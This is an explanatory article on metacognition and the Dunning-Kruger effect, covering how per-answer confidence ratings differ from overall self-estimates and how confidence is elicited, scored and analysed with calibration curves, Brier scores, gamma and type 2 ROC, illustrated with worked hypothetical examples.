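# Confidence ratings after each answer and the Dunning-Kruger effect

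## What does it mean to know where your errors are?

Metacognition is judging one's own thinking, which on a test means judging whether one's answers are right. Psychologists study it by asking people how sure they are of an answer, or how well they think they did overall, and comparing the replies with the actual results. The best-known claim from such comparisons is the Dunning-Kruger effect, roughly that the people who do worst on a test overrate themselves the most. Whether those people are unaware of their errors depends a good deal on what counts as being aware of an error.

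Suppose Anna and Ben each work through ten arithmetic problems and get six right. When the examiner asks how it went, both say "about six", so their estimates of the total are equally good. The examiner then hands back the unmarked papers and asks them to find their four wrong answers. Anna can point to all four, but Ben can't tell which of his are wrong. He said six because he usually gets a little over half of such problems right, and no answer on the page looks worse to him than any other. If he picks four at random, on average 1.6 of them will be wrong and 2.4 will be right.

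So both know how many errors they made, but only Anna knows which answers are wrong. With five minutes left, she can rework four problems, while Ben has to start again from the first one.

The word *metacognition* covers both kinds of knowledge. The psychologist John Flavell introduced it in the 1970s to describe people's awareness of their own cognitive processes, as *Metacognitive deficits in major depressive disorder* (2025) recounts. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), the paper behind the Dunning-Kruger effect, uses it for the ability to know both how well one is performing and when one is likely to be right or wrong. Ben knows how well he is performing but can't tell when he is wrong.

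### Asking about the total and asking about each answer

A *global self-estimate* is a person's single judgement of how they did on a whole test. A *per-answer confidence rating* is how sure they say they are, right after giving an answer, that it is correct. In *The role of math anxiety in U.S. adults’ ability to metacognitively monitor*, Pearl, Thompson and colleagues (2026) collected both from American adults who worked through 24 fraction problems. After each problem, participants rated their confidence on a scale where 0 meant none and 100 meant complete confidence. At the end they estimated how many of the 24 they had answered correctly. A participant could estimate that total accurately yet be no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

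Global self-estimates can be absolute or relative. An absolute estimate is a count, like Anna's six. A relative estimate is a place among other people, usually a percentile: to put yourself at the 70th percentile is to say that you did better than about 70 in every hundred people who took the test. No amount of insight into one's own paper is enough for that. Six out of ten is a poor score if most people got nine and a good one if most got four, and Anna, who can find every mistake she made, may have no idea which of these is the case. (Pearl and colleagues use "relative accuracy" for something quite different, namely how well a person's ratings sort that person's own right answers from the wrong ones. The overlap in vocabulary is unfortunate.)

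Now suppose that after each answer, Anna and Ben had stated the probability that it was right, and that a third person, Carla, had done the same and also got six.

| | Right answers | Confidence in each right answer | Confidence in each wrong answer | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 of 10 | 90% | 15% | 60% |
| Ben | 6 of 10 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Carla | 6 of 10 | 95% | 75% | 87% |

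*Calibration* is the match between stated probability and success rate. When well-calibrated people are 70% sure of their answers, they are right 70% of the time. Ben's calibration is perfect because he said 60% ten times and was right six times. Anna's is about as good as ten answers could show, since calibration describes success rates over many answers. Carla's is bad because she gave four answers a 75% chance of being right and all four were wrong.

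*Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Ben comes last on this measure because his ratings don't separate them at all. Carla does as well as Anna because, like Anna, she rated every right answer higher than every wrong one.

Whether Carla knows where her errors are depends on what the examiner asks. If asked to cross out the answers she believes are wrong, she will cross out none, because she thinks each is more likely right than not. But if asked to name the four answers she trusts least, she will name exactly the four errors. Her confidence is too high throughout, but it is still lower for every error than for any correct answer. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) warn that researchers often confuse the overall level of someone's confidence with how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

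Sensitivity depends partly on skill, which matters a great deal when the people under study are bad at the task. Fleming and Lau give the limiting case of someone who performs at chance on a task with two options. Half of the answers are right, but only by luck, so the person can't tell them from the wrong ones by examining their own thinking. *Metacognitive efficiency* is sensitivity relative to what the person's performance on the task allows. Someone weak at arithmetic may be bad at telling their right answers from their wrong ones and still be making full use of the little information they have.

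### Three things called overconfidence

Carla is overconfident in the sense that applies most directly to per-answer ratings, because her average stated probability, 87%, is higher than the 60% of answers she got right. Psychologists also use the word for other things, which causes a fair amount of confusion. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three meanings.

*Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student who got three quiz questions right believes she got five. *Overplacement* is ranking yourself too high among others, as when a student thinks her score is the best in the class but half the class beat her. *Overprecision* is being too certain that a belief is accurate, even if the belief is unflattering. In Moore and Healy's example, 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five on a ten-question quiz, but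 20 of them scored above five. If their certainty were justified, at most ten would have.

A person can easily be overconfident about their own score and underconfident about how they rank against others. Moore and Healy explain this by noting that after a test, people have a hazy idea of their own score and a hazier one of everyone else's. Both guesses lean towards what the person expected beforehand, and the guess about other people leans further. Suppose a class expects an average of seven out of ten, but the quiz is so hard that the average is three. A student who got three might guess that she got four and that the average was six. She has overestimated her score, but she also believes she did below average when she matched it. Whether a researcher calls her overconfident or underconfident therefore depends on whether they look only at scores or only at rankings.

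Per-answer ratings cannot separate all three meanings of overconfidence. Someone who is 90% sure of every answer but right on only half of them overestimates their performance and is also too certain of each belief, and the ratings do not show these as separate faults. Moore and Healy point out that the two can hardly be separated when each question has two options, because anyone excessively sure that they had picked the wrong option would be excessively sure that the other was right, and would have picked it instead. They consider this a drawback of rating single answers, and in their own experiment they asked about whole sets of questions.

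### The pattern, and what people take it to say

The Dunning-Kruger pattern is that people with the lowest scores overestimate themselves the most in global self-estimates. The *estimation error* is the person's estimate minus their actual score or percentile, so it is positive when they overestimate. The idea comes from four studies of Cornell undergraduates that Kruger and Dunning published in 1999. The lowest-scoring quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic placed themselves far too high among their peers.

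The Dunning-Kruger effect has changed meaning in popular use. Scientific American's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Isn't What You Think It Is* quotes the comedian John Cleese, who took it to mean that really stupid people cannot possibly know that they are really stupid. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) give the slogan as "stupid people are too stupid to know they are stupid".

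The original claim was about skill at a particular task. Kruger and Dunning state in a footnote that by "incompetent" they mean less competent than one's peers, which is a matter of degree, and that they make no claim about how the same people would do in other domains. A student in the bottom quarter on grammar may be in the top quarter on arithmetic. If the pattern holds, she should greatly overestimate how she did on the grammar test and be only slightly off on the arithmetic test, perhaps underestimating herself. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning says that the effect is not about being stupid and that his biggest regret is that people use it as an insult.

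The worst performers can overestimate themselves by a lot and still rate themselves below the best performers. If someone at the 15th percentile guesses the 50th, and someone at the 85th guesses the 75th, the low scorer is off by 35 points and the high scorer by only 10, but the high scorer still gives the higher estimate. Average percentile estimates typically follow this pattern. The other popular mistake is to think that the worst performers rate themselves above the best. Yarkoni (2010), in *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn’t*, stresses that Kruger and Dunning never claimed this. They write that their low scorers "had an inkling" of being less talented than those at the top. Yarkoni's guess, which is plausible, is that people make this mistake because they would like to believe that braggarts are bad at what they brag about.

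### The explanation

Kruger and Dunning also offered an explanation for the pattern, now usually called the *dual-burden account*, in which lack of skill causes both the errors and the failure to notice them. They argued that in some domains, producing a right answer takes the same knowledge as recognising one, so people who lack that knowledge make mistakes and cannot see them. Since people generally choose the answer that seems best to them, they believe their unnoticed mistakes are correct answers. If they make enough of these mistakes, they conclude that they did well overall.

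Someone who believes that you add fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms will work out 1/2 + 1/3 as 2/5. Checking the sum by the same rule gives 2/5 again, so the answer seems right. But judging an answer can take partly different knowledge from producing it. A person who notices that 2/5 is smaller than the 1/2 they started with has good reason to distrust the answer, even without knowing the correct method.

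Kruger and Dunning did not mean their account to cover every kind of skill. They contrast grammar and logic with sports, where a person can understand the game well and still be unable to play it. Dunning told Nautilus that he knows he is a horrible golfer because he can see where the ball goes. Kruger and Dunning also hold that people do not overrate themselves at tasks where they cannot even begin to produce an answer. For example, few people imagine that they can translate Slovenian proverbs.

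The pattern could hold without the explanation, and the explanation without the pattern. If everyone who took the arithmetic test said "about six" whatever their score, the person with two right would overestimate by four and the person with six right would be accurate, but we still wouldn't know whether the low scorer was any worse at spotting errors. Now suppose Dora gets three problems right, cannot tell which three, and gives every answer a 30% chance of being right. She has no metacognitive sensitivity, yet she does not overestimate herself. So the dual-burden account requires that unskilled people not only fail to spot their errors but also take them for correct answers. This is plausible for the person with the wrong rule for fractions, but much less plausible for someone who knows that they are guessing.

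People use the name "Dunning-Kruger effect" for different things. McIntosh and colleagues use it for the pattern. Dunning says in the interview that many people do the same, but he also includes the mechanism that connects poor performance to the failure to recognise it. A critic can therefore accept every number in the 1999 paper and still deny that the effect, in Dunning's sense, exists.

McIntosh and colleagues distinguish a weaker and a stronger reading of the claim that the unskilled are worse at spotting their errors. On the weaker reading, low scorers have lower metacognitive sensitivity, which would be unsurprising because they have less knowledge to judge with. On the stronger reading, they also have lower metacognitive efficiency, meaning they make worse use of the knowledge they do have. The 1999 argument that people use the same knowledge to answer and to check their answers seems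 to need only the weaker reading.

A global self-estimate cannot distinguish between these possibilities. If Dora reports a total of three, she looks as perceptive as a person who got three right and could say which three. This is why McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, suggest asking people how confident they feel in each answer instead of asking them to estimate their total score.

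## How should people be asked for their confidence?

A researcher who asks people how confident they are in each answer has to decide which scale to use, when to ask, and whether to offer a reward. A bad choice can make it impossible to tell whether anyone is overconfident, or can even reward people for exaggerating their confidence.

### Percentages and words

If Dora says she is 70% confident in each of many answers, we can count whether about 70% of them are right. If she marks them "rather sure" instead, we can't tell whether she is overconfident, because nobody knows how often someone who is rather sure ought to be right. Ackerman (2023), in *Bird’s-Eye View of Cue Integration*, computes overconfidence as mean confidence minus the success rate, which only makes sense if both numbers are in the same unit. Subtracting a score of six out of ten from a mean rating of 3 on a five-point scale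 doesn't measure anything. A researcher could declare that "rather sure" means 75%, but then the amount of overconfidence would depend on that choice.

Verbal and four-point scales can still reveal metacognitive sensitivity. If the answers that Dora marks "very sure" are right more often than the ones she marks "unsure", she has some, whatever the words mean to her. These scales cause problems when researchers use them to compare people's levels of confidence. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide for teachers on the online learning platform, avoids words like "sure" because they mean different things to different people.

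A numerical confidence scale also needs instructions explaining that the number is the chance of being right. Otherwise, someone who enters 50 on a scale like the one in Pearl and colleagues' fractions study may mean "moderately confident" rather than "as likely wrong as right".

To learn how students understand these questions, Koevoets-Beach, Kurdi and Balabanoff (2025), in *Considerations for Designing Measures of Confidence*, interviewed ten American undergraduates who had recently finished general chemistry. Each student saw five wordings of the question and five scales, chose a favourite pair, and tried it on a new problem. Most preferred to be asked about their "understanding", which the students took to be about the chemistry. They took "confidence" to be partly about test-taking, and one student felt confident in every answer because they had eliminated the other options.

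Koevoets-Beach and colleagues recommend the "understanding" wording for getting students to reflect on what they know, but it is the wrong wording for finding out whether people can spot their errors. A student can understand a concept and still make an arithmetic mistake. A student can also find the right answer by eliminating three bad options, which is a good reason to think the answer is right even without understanding the concept. Since the study consisted of interviews, it can't show which scale best tracks correct answers.

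Some of the students found a scale from 1 to 100 overwhelming, and one objected that the same feeling might be a 70 for one person and a 90 for another. That is true, but if the ratings are percentage chances of being right, the difference shows how well each person judges their own accuracy. If both are right 80% of the time, the first is underconfident and the second overconfident. Koevoets-Beach and colleagues review earlier research suggesting that scales with fewer than four steps are less precise and that going beyond seven adds little precision. For a question with five options, the choices might be 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%.

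### Where the scale should start

Those choices start at 20% because someone who picks one of five options at random is right 20% of the time. With two options, the guessing rate is 50%. For an open numerical answer, such as the result of a long multiplication, the guessing rate is practically zero, so the scale should run from 0 to 100%.

For true-or-false questions, a confidence scale that starts below 50% causes errors. Suppose Ben has no idea about ten such questions and the scale runs from 0 to 100%. He may well enter 0% for each to mean "I'm guessing". He then gets about five right, so he is counted as underconfident by about 50 percentage points, even though he knew he was guessing. An entry of 30% doesn't make sense either, because he should then have picked the other answer.

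Guessers who read the scale correctly will choose its lowest value. Those who misread it can only err upwards, so a group of guessers will look somewhat overconfident on average. This is one way random guessers can contribute to the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

### Bets

Psychologists have also tried to measure confidence without asking about it. In *post-decision wagering*, people answer and then bet points or money on being right. Psychologists hope that bets will measure what people believe more objectively than ratings do, and give people a motive to reveal it.

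*Putting post-decision wagering to the test* (Versteeg and Steendijk, 2019) compared bets with confidence ratings among 71 first-year biomedical students in Leiden. The students answered ten multiple-choice questions on the physiology of the heart and circulation before a seminar and ten similar ones after it. Three seminar groups (42 students) rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("completely unsure") to 5 ("very sure"). The other two groups (29 students) bet one to five points on each answer, winning the points if it was right and losing them if it was wrong.

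| Before the seminar | Ratings | Bets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 10 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Mean confidence, 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Right answers given the maximum | 16% | 44% |
| Wrong answers given the maximum | 6% | 26% |

The bettors knew about as much as the raters but appeared far more confident. After the seminar they staked the full five points on 90% of their right answers and 53% of their wrong ones, compared with 44% and 10% for the raters. Some students said they readily went "all in" when they were not completely sure. Versteeg and Steendijk had expected bets to match knowledge better than ratings would, but they concluded that teachers should stay with the rating scale.

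They were surprised that the students took such risks, but betting the full five points is the best choice for a student who is more than 50% sure. A student who is 60% sure and bets five points can expect to win 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 point, compared with 0.2 for a one-point bet. Below 50%, the smallest bet is best, so a student who wants the most points has no reason to bet two, three or four. The published percentages imply that before the seminar, virtually all bets above three points on wrong answers were for the full five.

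So the trial is good evidence against this payoff rule, but weak evidence against rewards in general. It is also weak evidence that ratings are more accurate, because the correlation between students' average confidence and their scores did not differ significantly between the methods. That correlation also doesn't show whether each student was more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Versteeg and Steendijk assigned the methods to whole seminar groups, so some of the difference could come from the groups.

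Another problem with bets is that people differ in how much they mind losing, so a low bet may come from doubt or from a dislike of losing points. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, warn that people's responses to gains and losses can confound wagers as a measure of awareness.

### Before, during or after the answer

A confidence rating given before the attempt is a prediction. People can base it on how hard the problem looks and how good they think they are at such problems, but not on their answer, so it is useful for studying which problems people choose to attempt but of little use for studying whether they notice errors.

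People can estimate their overall performance at the end of the test, but by then they may have forgotten which answers they doubted. This estimate can also differ from the confidence ratings the same people give after each answer. Double and Birney (2019) note in their review, *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, that judgments of a whole test typically show less overconfidence than ratings of single items.

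Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, compared the two remaining options, asking for confidence during the answer and asking just after it. Students saw two squares of dots for about a sixth of a second and decided which had more. In some blocks they only chose left or right, in others they chose and then rated their confidence, and in others they did both at once by picking "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" or "definitely right". They were right 79% of the time without a rating, 80% when the rating came afterwards and 71% when they did both at once. Some of that loss may be because four buttons are harder to choose among than two, but it is still safer to ask for confidence after people have answered.

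### Making honesty pay

Most researchers ask people to be honest. If something depends on the rating, such as an exam grade, the scoring has to reward honesty. It does so if the scoring rule is *proper*, meaning that people get the highest expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

Karlsson and Lunander (2025), in *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions*, built such a rule for a statistics test at Örebro University. A right answer earns 0.70 points if the student stated 70% confidence and 0.90 if she stated 90%. A wrong answer loses points, and the penalty rises faster and faster as the stated confidence increases. The table shows the scores a student could expect if she is really 70% sure of an answer to a four-option question. The last column shows what she could expect if she won or lost the amount she stated, as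 the students in Leiden did.

| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong | Expected points | Expected points if she wins or loses the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.24 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.55 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.45 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −5.00 | −0.80 | 0.40 |

Under the proper rule she does best by saying 70%. When she wins or loses her stake, she does best by claiming certainty.

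The rule works because a small increase in stated confidence *x* raises the penalty for a wrong answer *x*/(1 − *x*) times as much as it raises the reward for a right one. At 70% this ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, so one more percentage point adds 0.01 to the reward and about 0.0233 to the penalty. For a student who is right seven times in ten, the average gain of 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 is cancelled by the average loss of 0.3 × 0.0233 ≈ 0.007. Raising her stated confidence improves her average score until she reaches 70% and lowers it after that.

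Adding up these small steps gives the points for a wrong answer, *x* + ln(1 − *x*) + *C*. With *k* options, Karlsson and Lunander set *C* to ln(*k*/(*k* − 1)) − 1/(*k* − 1), so that someone who honestly reports a pure guess has an expected score of zero. At 100% the formula would give an infinite penalty, so they cap the penalty at five points. The cap makes it worthwhile to claim certainty once you are more than about 99.3% sure, but this distortion is small and the cap makes the test usable. Other proper rules include the Brier score, which researchers also use to measure accuracy.

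Students don't need to do this calculation during an examination. Karlsson and Lunander spent fifteen minutes explaining the scheme, handed out a table of penalties and told the students that honest reports would maximise their expected score.

*Certainty-based marking* is a simpler version with three levels, which Gardner-Medwin described in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*. Students choose a level for each answer. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks at levels 1, 2 and 3, and a wrong answer loses 0, 2 or 6. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected marks are *p* at level 1, 4*p* − 2 at level 2 and 9*p* − 6 at level 3. Level 1 therefore gives the highest expected marks when *p* is below 67%, level 2 when it is between 67% and 80%, and level 3 when it is above 80%. A student who is 70% sure can expect 0.7 marks at level 1, 0.8 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 3.

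In an early trial, Gardner-Medwin collected 107 anonymous practice sessions in which students used the scheme on true-or-false questions. They were right on 56% of their answers at level 1, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3. Each percentage falls within the range where the level chosen is the best choice. University College London later used the scheme in real exams. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) reports on 17 medical exams, each with more than 300 students and at least 250 questions.

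These results are encouraging, but three levels give only a coarse test of overconfidence. The students who chose level 3 were right 83% of the time. We can't tell from the marks whether they were 82% sure on average, which would be excellent calibration, or 97% sure, which would be overconfidence of 14 points. The students had also volunteered to practise this way, and they learned after each answer whether it was right. Immediate feedback is good for teaching, but in a study it would let people adjust their later ratings to their running score.

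Even a proper scoring rule guarantees honest ratings only from people who want the highest expected score. Wu, Vanerum and colleagues (2021), in *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items*, analysed six examinations taken by 334 physiotherapy students. By their estimates, students understated their certainty when they were likely to be right, to avoid losing points, and overstated it when they were likely to be wrong. Karlsson and Lunander's findings seem to show the opposite, since their typical student was right less often than stated at high confidence and more often than stated at low confidence. The findings may be compatible, because Wu and colleagues started from the estimated chance of success and Karlsson and Lunander from the stated confidence. If ratings are noisy, both patterns can hold for the same students.

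A pass mark does more damage, especially to a study of low scorers. A weak student who would fail by reporting her confidence honestly might pass if she claims to be certain and gets lucky. Karlsson and Lunander raise this possibility. They avoided a pass mark but gave bonus points by rank, with one point even for the worst fifth of the class. A student who expects to finish at the bottom then has little to lose by exaggerating. Either arrangement could make low scorers look unaware of their errors when they are only gambling.

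It is less clear whether researchers should pay for accurate ratings outside examinations. Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2024), in *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness and Literacy*, argue that they should. They measured confidence on a standard reasoning test with money at stake, and report that both paying people and measuring their confidence matter when measuring intelligence. But a complicated payment scheme also tests whether people understand it, and those who do badly on a quantitative test may find it hardest to follow.

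### Does rating one's confidence change performance?

Asking people to rate their confidence can change how well they do, an effect psychologists call *reactivity*. When this happens, the ratings no longer describe how people would have performed without them. A rating given after an answer cannot change that answer, but it can affect later ones.

Most of the evidence on reasoning comes from Double and Birney, who used Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people choose the piece that completes a visual pattern. According to their review, students in a 2017 experiment who rated their confidence after each item outperformed students who gave no ratings. In a second experiment, with older adults, rating their confidence improved the scores of people who had described themselves as confident reasoners and lowered the scores of people who had not, even after the researchers controlled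 for reasoning ability.

Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, then tested whether the word "confident" was responsible. They recruited people online, asked them to predict their scores on twelve Raven's items, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 34. After each item, the first group rated how confident they were in their answer. The second group rated how confident they were that two coloured squares were identical, and the third rated to what extent the squares were the same colour.

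The average scores were 7.1, 7.2 and 6.9, with no significant differences. But in both groups that kept seeing the word "confident", people who had predicted high scores did better than similar people in the third group. Because the second group never rated their own answers, Double and Birney concluded that seeing the word reminded people of what they already believed about their ability.

Their second experiment compared "How confident are you...?" with "How likely is it...?", again with a control group that rated colours. The averages were 6.0, 6.5 and 6.3, and once more did not differ significantly. This time, people who had predicted low scores did worse when asked how confident they were. Asking how likely it was had no significant effect of this kind.

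The evidence for replacing "confident" with "likely" everywhere is weak. When Double and Birney compared the two wordings directly, the difference in how they affected people with high and low predictions was not significant. The effect appeared among high predictors in the first experiment but low predictors in the second, and the key results in both only just reached significance. The wording made a clearer difference to the ratings. Their correlation with correct answers was 0.68 for "confident" and 0.44 for "likely", so changing the wording to protect performance may also change how metacognitively sensitive people seem.

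In other studies, giving ratings had little effect or was associated with worse performance. Double and Birney's review includes experiments on general knowledge and word puzzles in which ratings made little or no difference. It also includes a comparison of managers in which those who gave ratings did worse on Raven's matrices, but the managers came from two separate studies and may have differed in other ways. In the experiment with dots, rating afterwards had no detectable effect. Siedlecka, Litwin and Paulewicz (2025), in *Reporting Confidence Reduces the Benefits of Response Revisions*, found no evidence that having to assess confidence improves performance on simple perceptual and memory tasks. They found that it reduced how much people gained from revising their answers.

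The meta-analyses in Double and Birney's review concern other kinds of self-report, so they provide little evidence about ratings that people give after finishing a reasoning problem. In the studies pooled by one, people memorised pairs of words and judged how likely they were to remember each pair. Making the judgments slightly improved memory for related pairs but not for unrelated ones. Another covered 94 studies of thinking aloud, and found that saying thoughts aloud did not affect performance but having to explain them improved it.

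On present evidence, asking for confidence ratings probably has little effect on a group's average score, but it may help some people and hinder others. This could distort tests of the Dunning-Kruger effect. If ratings lower the scores of people who think little of their ability and raise the scores of people who think highly of it, confidence will match performance more closely than it would without ratings, and low scorers will look more self-aware than they are.

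Confidence ratings may also affect how people judge their overall performance. In another experiment that the review describes, people who rated their confidence throughout a reasoning task estimated their overall performance less accurately afterwards. They seemed to rely more on their initial predictions. A researcher who wants both measures should therefore ask some participants only for an overall estimate, and should ask another randomly chosen group for no ratings, to see whether giving ratings changes the scores.

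### Too few items, careless answers and unused scales

Twenty questions are enough to describe a class but too few to describe one person. If Dora has a 50% chance on each of twenty questions, luck alone will typically move her score about 11 points away from 50%, so an apparent overconfidence of 10 points could easily be luck. Checking her calibration at 70% is harder still, because she may give that rating only four or five times. Measuring her sensitivity also requires a fair number of both right and wrong answers, so the test should be neither very easy nor very hard for her.

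Asking more questions in one sitting solves only part of the problem. Rahnev (2025) examined measures of metacognition and found that all of them had very high split-half reliability, meaning that two halves of the same data gave similar results. But most had poor test-retest reliability, so even a precise result may not predict the same person's result a week later.

Careless participants are a particular problem in research on low scorers. Someone who clicks through an online test without reading it gets a low score, and if they also click near the top of the confidence scale, their results look the same as those of someone who is unskilled and unaware of it. Double and Birney discarded everyone who got two or fewer of the twelve Raven's items right, which removed 23 of 125 people in one experiment and 41 of 162 in the other. With eight options per item, random clicking yields 1.5 right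 answers on average, so the cut-off makes sense for their purpose, but in a study of the Dunning-Kruger effect it would exclude real low scorers along with careless participants. Response times and simple attention checks are better grounds for exclusion because they don't depend directly on the score.

Many people use only part of the scale. Someone who enters 80% for every answer may have doubted some of them without reporting it, but the ratings will show no sensitivity. This is more likely when the scale has a middle option. In the interviews by Koevoets-Beach and colleagues, students said they would choose "average" when unsure to avoid committing to either side, and without a middle option some would have moved to the lower half. A percentage scale has the same weakness at 50%, which can mean an even chance or "no idea". Koevoets-Beach and colleagues mention an older practice of easing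 people in before asking them to put numbers on their beliefs. A few practice questions, some trivial and some impossible, would give everyone a reason to use both ends of the scale before the ratings count.

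## What can be calculated from the ratings?

Suppose Anna and Ben take another test of ten problems and state, after each answer, the probability that it is right. Again each of them gets six right.

| | Confidence in the six right answers (%) | Confidence in the four wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90, 90, 80, 80, 70, 70 | 60, 50, 30, 20 |
| Ben | 60, 70, 60, 70, 60, 70 | 70, 60, 60, 60 |

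Each row adds up to 640, so Anna's and Ben's ratings both average 64%. Both were right 60% of the time, so both are overconfident by 4 percentage points. Anna's ratings are more useful than Ben's, but overconfidence doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the two averages, not on which rating went with which answer. Shuffling Anna's ten ratings among her answers would still leave her overconfident by 4 points.

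### The gap between right and wrong

The easiest way to use each rating together with its answer is to subtract a person's mean confidence when wrong from their mean confidence when right. The gap is 80 − 40 = 40 points for Anna and 65 − 62.5 = 2.5 points for Ben. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) calls this perhaps the simplest and most intuitive measure, though researchers seldom use it.

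The gap depends on how much of the scale a person uses. Carla was 95% sure of her right answers and 75% sure of her wrong ones. Her gap of 20 points is half the size of Anna's, even though both of them rated every right answer above every wrong one.

A correlation allows for this. We can code each right answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0, then calculate the Pearson correlation between these codes and the ratings. Psychologists call this correlation *phi*. It is 0.86 for Anna and 0.25 for Ben. Carla scores 1 because she used one rating for all her right answers and a lower one for all her wrong ones. Anna scores below 1 only because she was more confident in some of her right answers than in others, which isn't really a fault.

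### Calibration curves and the Brier score

To draw a *calibration curve*, a researcher groups the answers by stated confidence and plots the percentage right in each group against that confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point is on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence. Ben's curve has two points. He was right on three of the six answers he rated 60% and three of the four he rated 70%, so he was overconfident by 10 percentage points at the lower level and underconfident by 5 at the higher one.

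A calibration curve can show errors that cancel out in the average. Suppose someone rates half their answers 90% and gets 80% of those right, and rates the other half 60% and gets 70% of those right. Their average confidence and their accuracy are both 75%, so their overall overconfidence is zero, but they are 10 points overconfident at the higher rating and 10 points underconfident at the lower one.

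One person rarely gives the same rating often enough to produce a reliable calibration curve. Researchers can get enough answers by pooling a group, but if half the group is overconfident and half underconfident, the pooled curve may be close to the diagonal without matching any individual's curve.

The *Brier score* condenses the ratings into one number, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A lower score is better. Anna's right answers at 90% each add (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, while her wrong answer at 60% adds (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. Her ten squares add up to 1.02 and Ben's to 2.32, so their scores are 0.102 and 0.232. Ben's score is barely better than the 0.24 that someone would get if they knew only that they usually get 60% right and said 60% every time.

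A Brier score can be bad for different reasons, and a decomposition that Fleming and Lau set out shows which applies. It uses three quantities:

- The *outcome index* is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion right. It depends only on the test score.
- *Calibration error* is the squared distance between stated confidence and the success rate at that level of confidence, averaged over all answers.
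- *Resolution* is the squared distance between the success rate at each level and the overall success rate, averaged in the same way. It is high when different ratings go with very different chances of being right.

The Brier score is the outcome index plus the calibration error minus the resolution. For Ben, the calibration error is [6 × (0.6 − 0.5)² + 4 × (0.7 − 0.75)²]/10 = 0.007 and the resolution is [6 × (0.5 − 0.6)² + 4 × (0.75 − 0.6)²]/10 = 0.015.

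| | Outcome index | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.240 | 0.102 | 0.240 | 0.102 |
| Ben | 0.240 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.232 |
| Carla | 0.240 | 0.227 | 0.240 | 0.227 |

Ben and Carla have nearly the same Brier score for different reasons. Ben is well calibrated, but his confidence barely differs between right and wrong answers. Carla's ratings separate her right answers from her wrong ones perfectly, but she is far too confident in the wrong ones.

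Anna's calibration error is larger than Ben's partly because she spread ten answers over seven ratings. A rating she used only once has a success rate of either 0% or 100%, so a single answer rated 60% will look badly calibrated whether it is right or wrong.

Brier scores are also a poor way to compare people of different skill, because the outcome index is smaller for people who are nearly always right. Someone who gets 95% right and says 95% every time scores 0.0475, less than half of Anna's 0.102, even though their ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

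### Gamma, and what happens to ties

Many psychologists prefer a measure that uses only the order of the ratings. The most common, especially in research on memory, is *gamma*. It is calculated by pairing each of a person's right answers with each of their wrong ones. A pair is concordant if the right answer has the higher rating and discordant if the wrong one does. Gamma is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the sum of the two. It ranges from −1 to 1.

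Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. All of Anna's are concordant, so her gamma is 1. Ben has nine concordant pairs (a right answer at 70% against a wrong one at 60%) and three discordant ones, so his gamma is (9 − 3)/(9 + 3) = 0.5. That seems high, given that his confidence averaged only 2.5 points more when he was right.

The formula overstates how well Ben's ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones because it drops his other twelve pairs, half of the total, in which both answers have the same rating. Suppose he had rated nine answers 60% and one right answer 70%. Then 20 pairs would tie, the remaining four would be concordant, and his gamma would be 1, the same as Anna's.

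A coarser scale produces more ties. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, show the effect on gamma with made-up data from one person who rates 50 items on a scale from 0 to 100%. When the same ratings are sorted into ten bins, gamma is 0.904. It rises to 0.915 with five bins and 0.932 with two.

Gamma also depends on how freely people give high ratings. Fleming and Lau describe someone who rates every answer low out of modesty. That person's ratings can't show any link between confidence and accuracy, even if the person privately knows which answers are wrong. Fleming and Lau also cite simulations in which this dependence could make two groups appear to differ in sensitivity when they differ only in how high they rate their confidence.

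### The type 2 ROC curve

Ties are less of a problem if we count each one as half a success. Ben then has 9 + 6 = 15 successes out of 24, or 0.625. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties split evenly. It is also the area under a curve called the *type 2 ROC* (receiver operating characteristic). "Type 2" refers to judgements about one's own answer, while "type 1" refers to judgements about the question.

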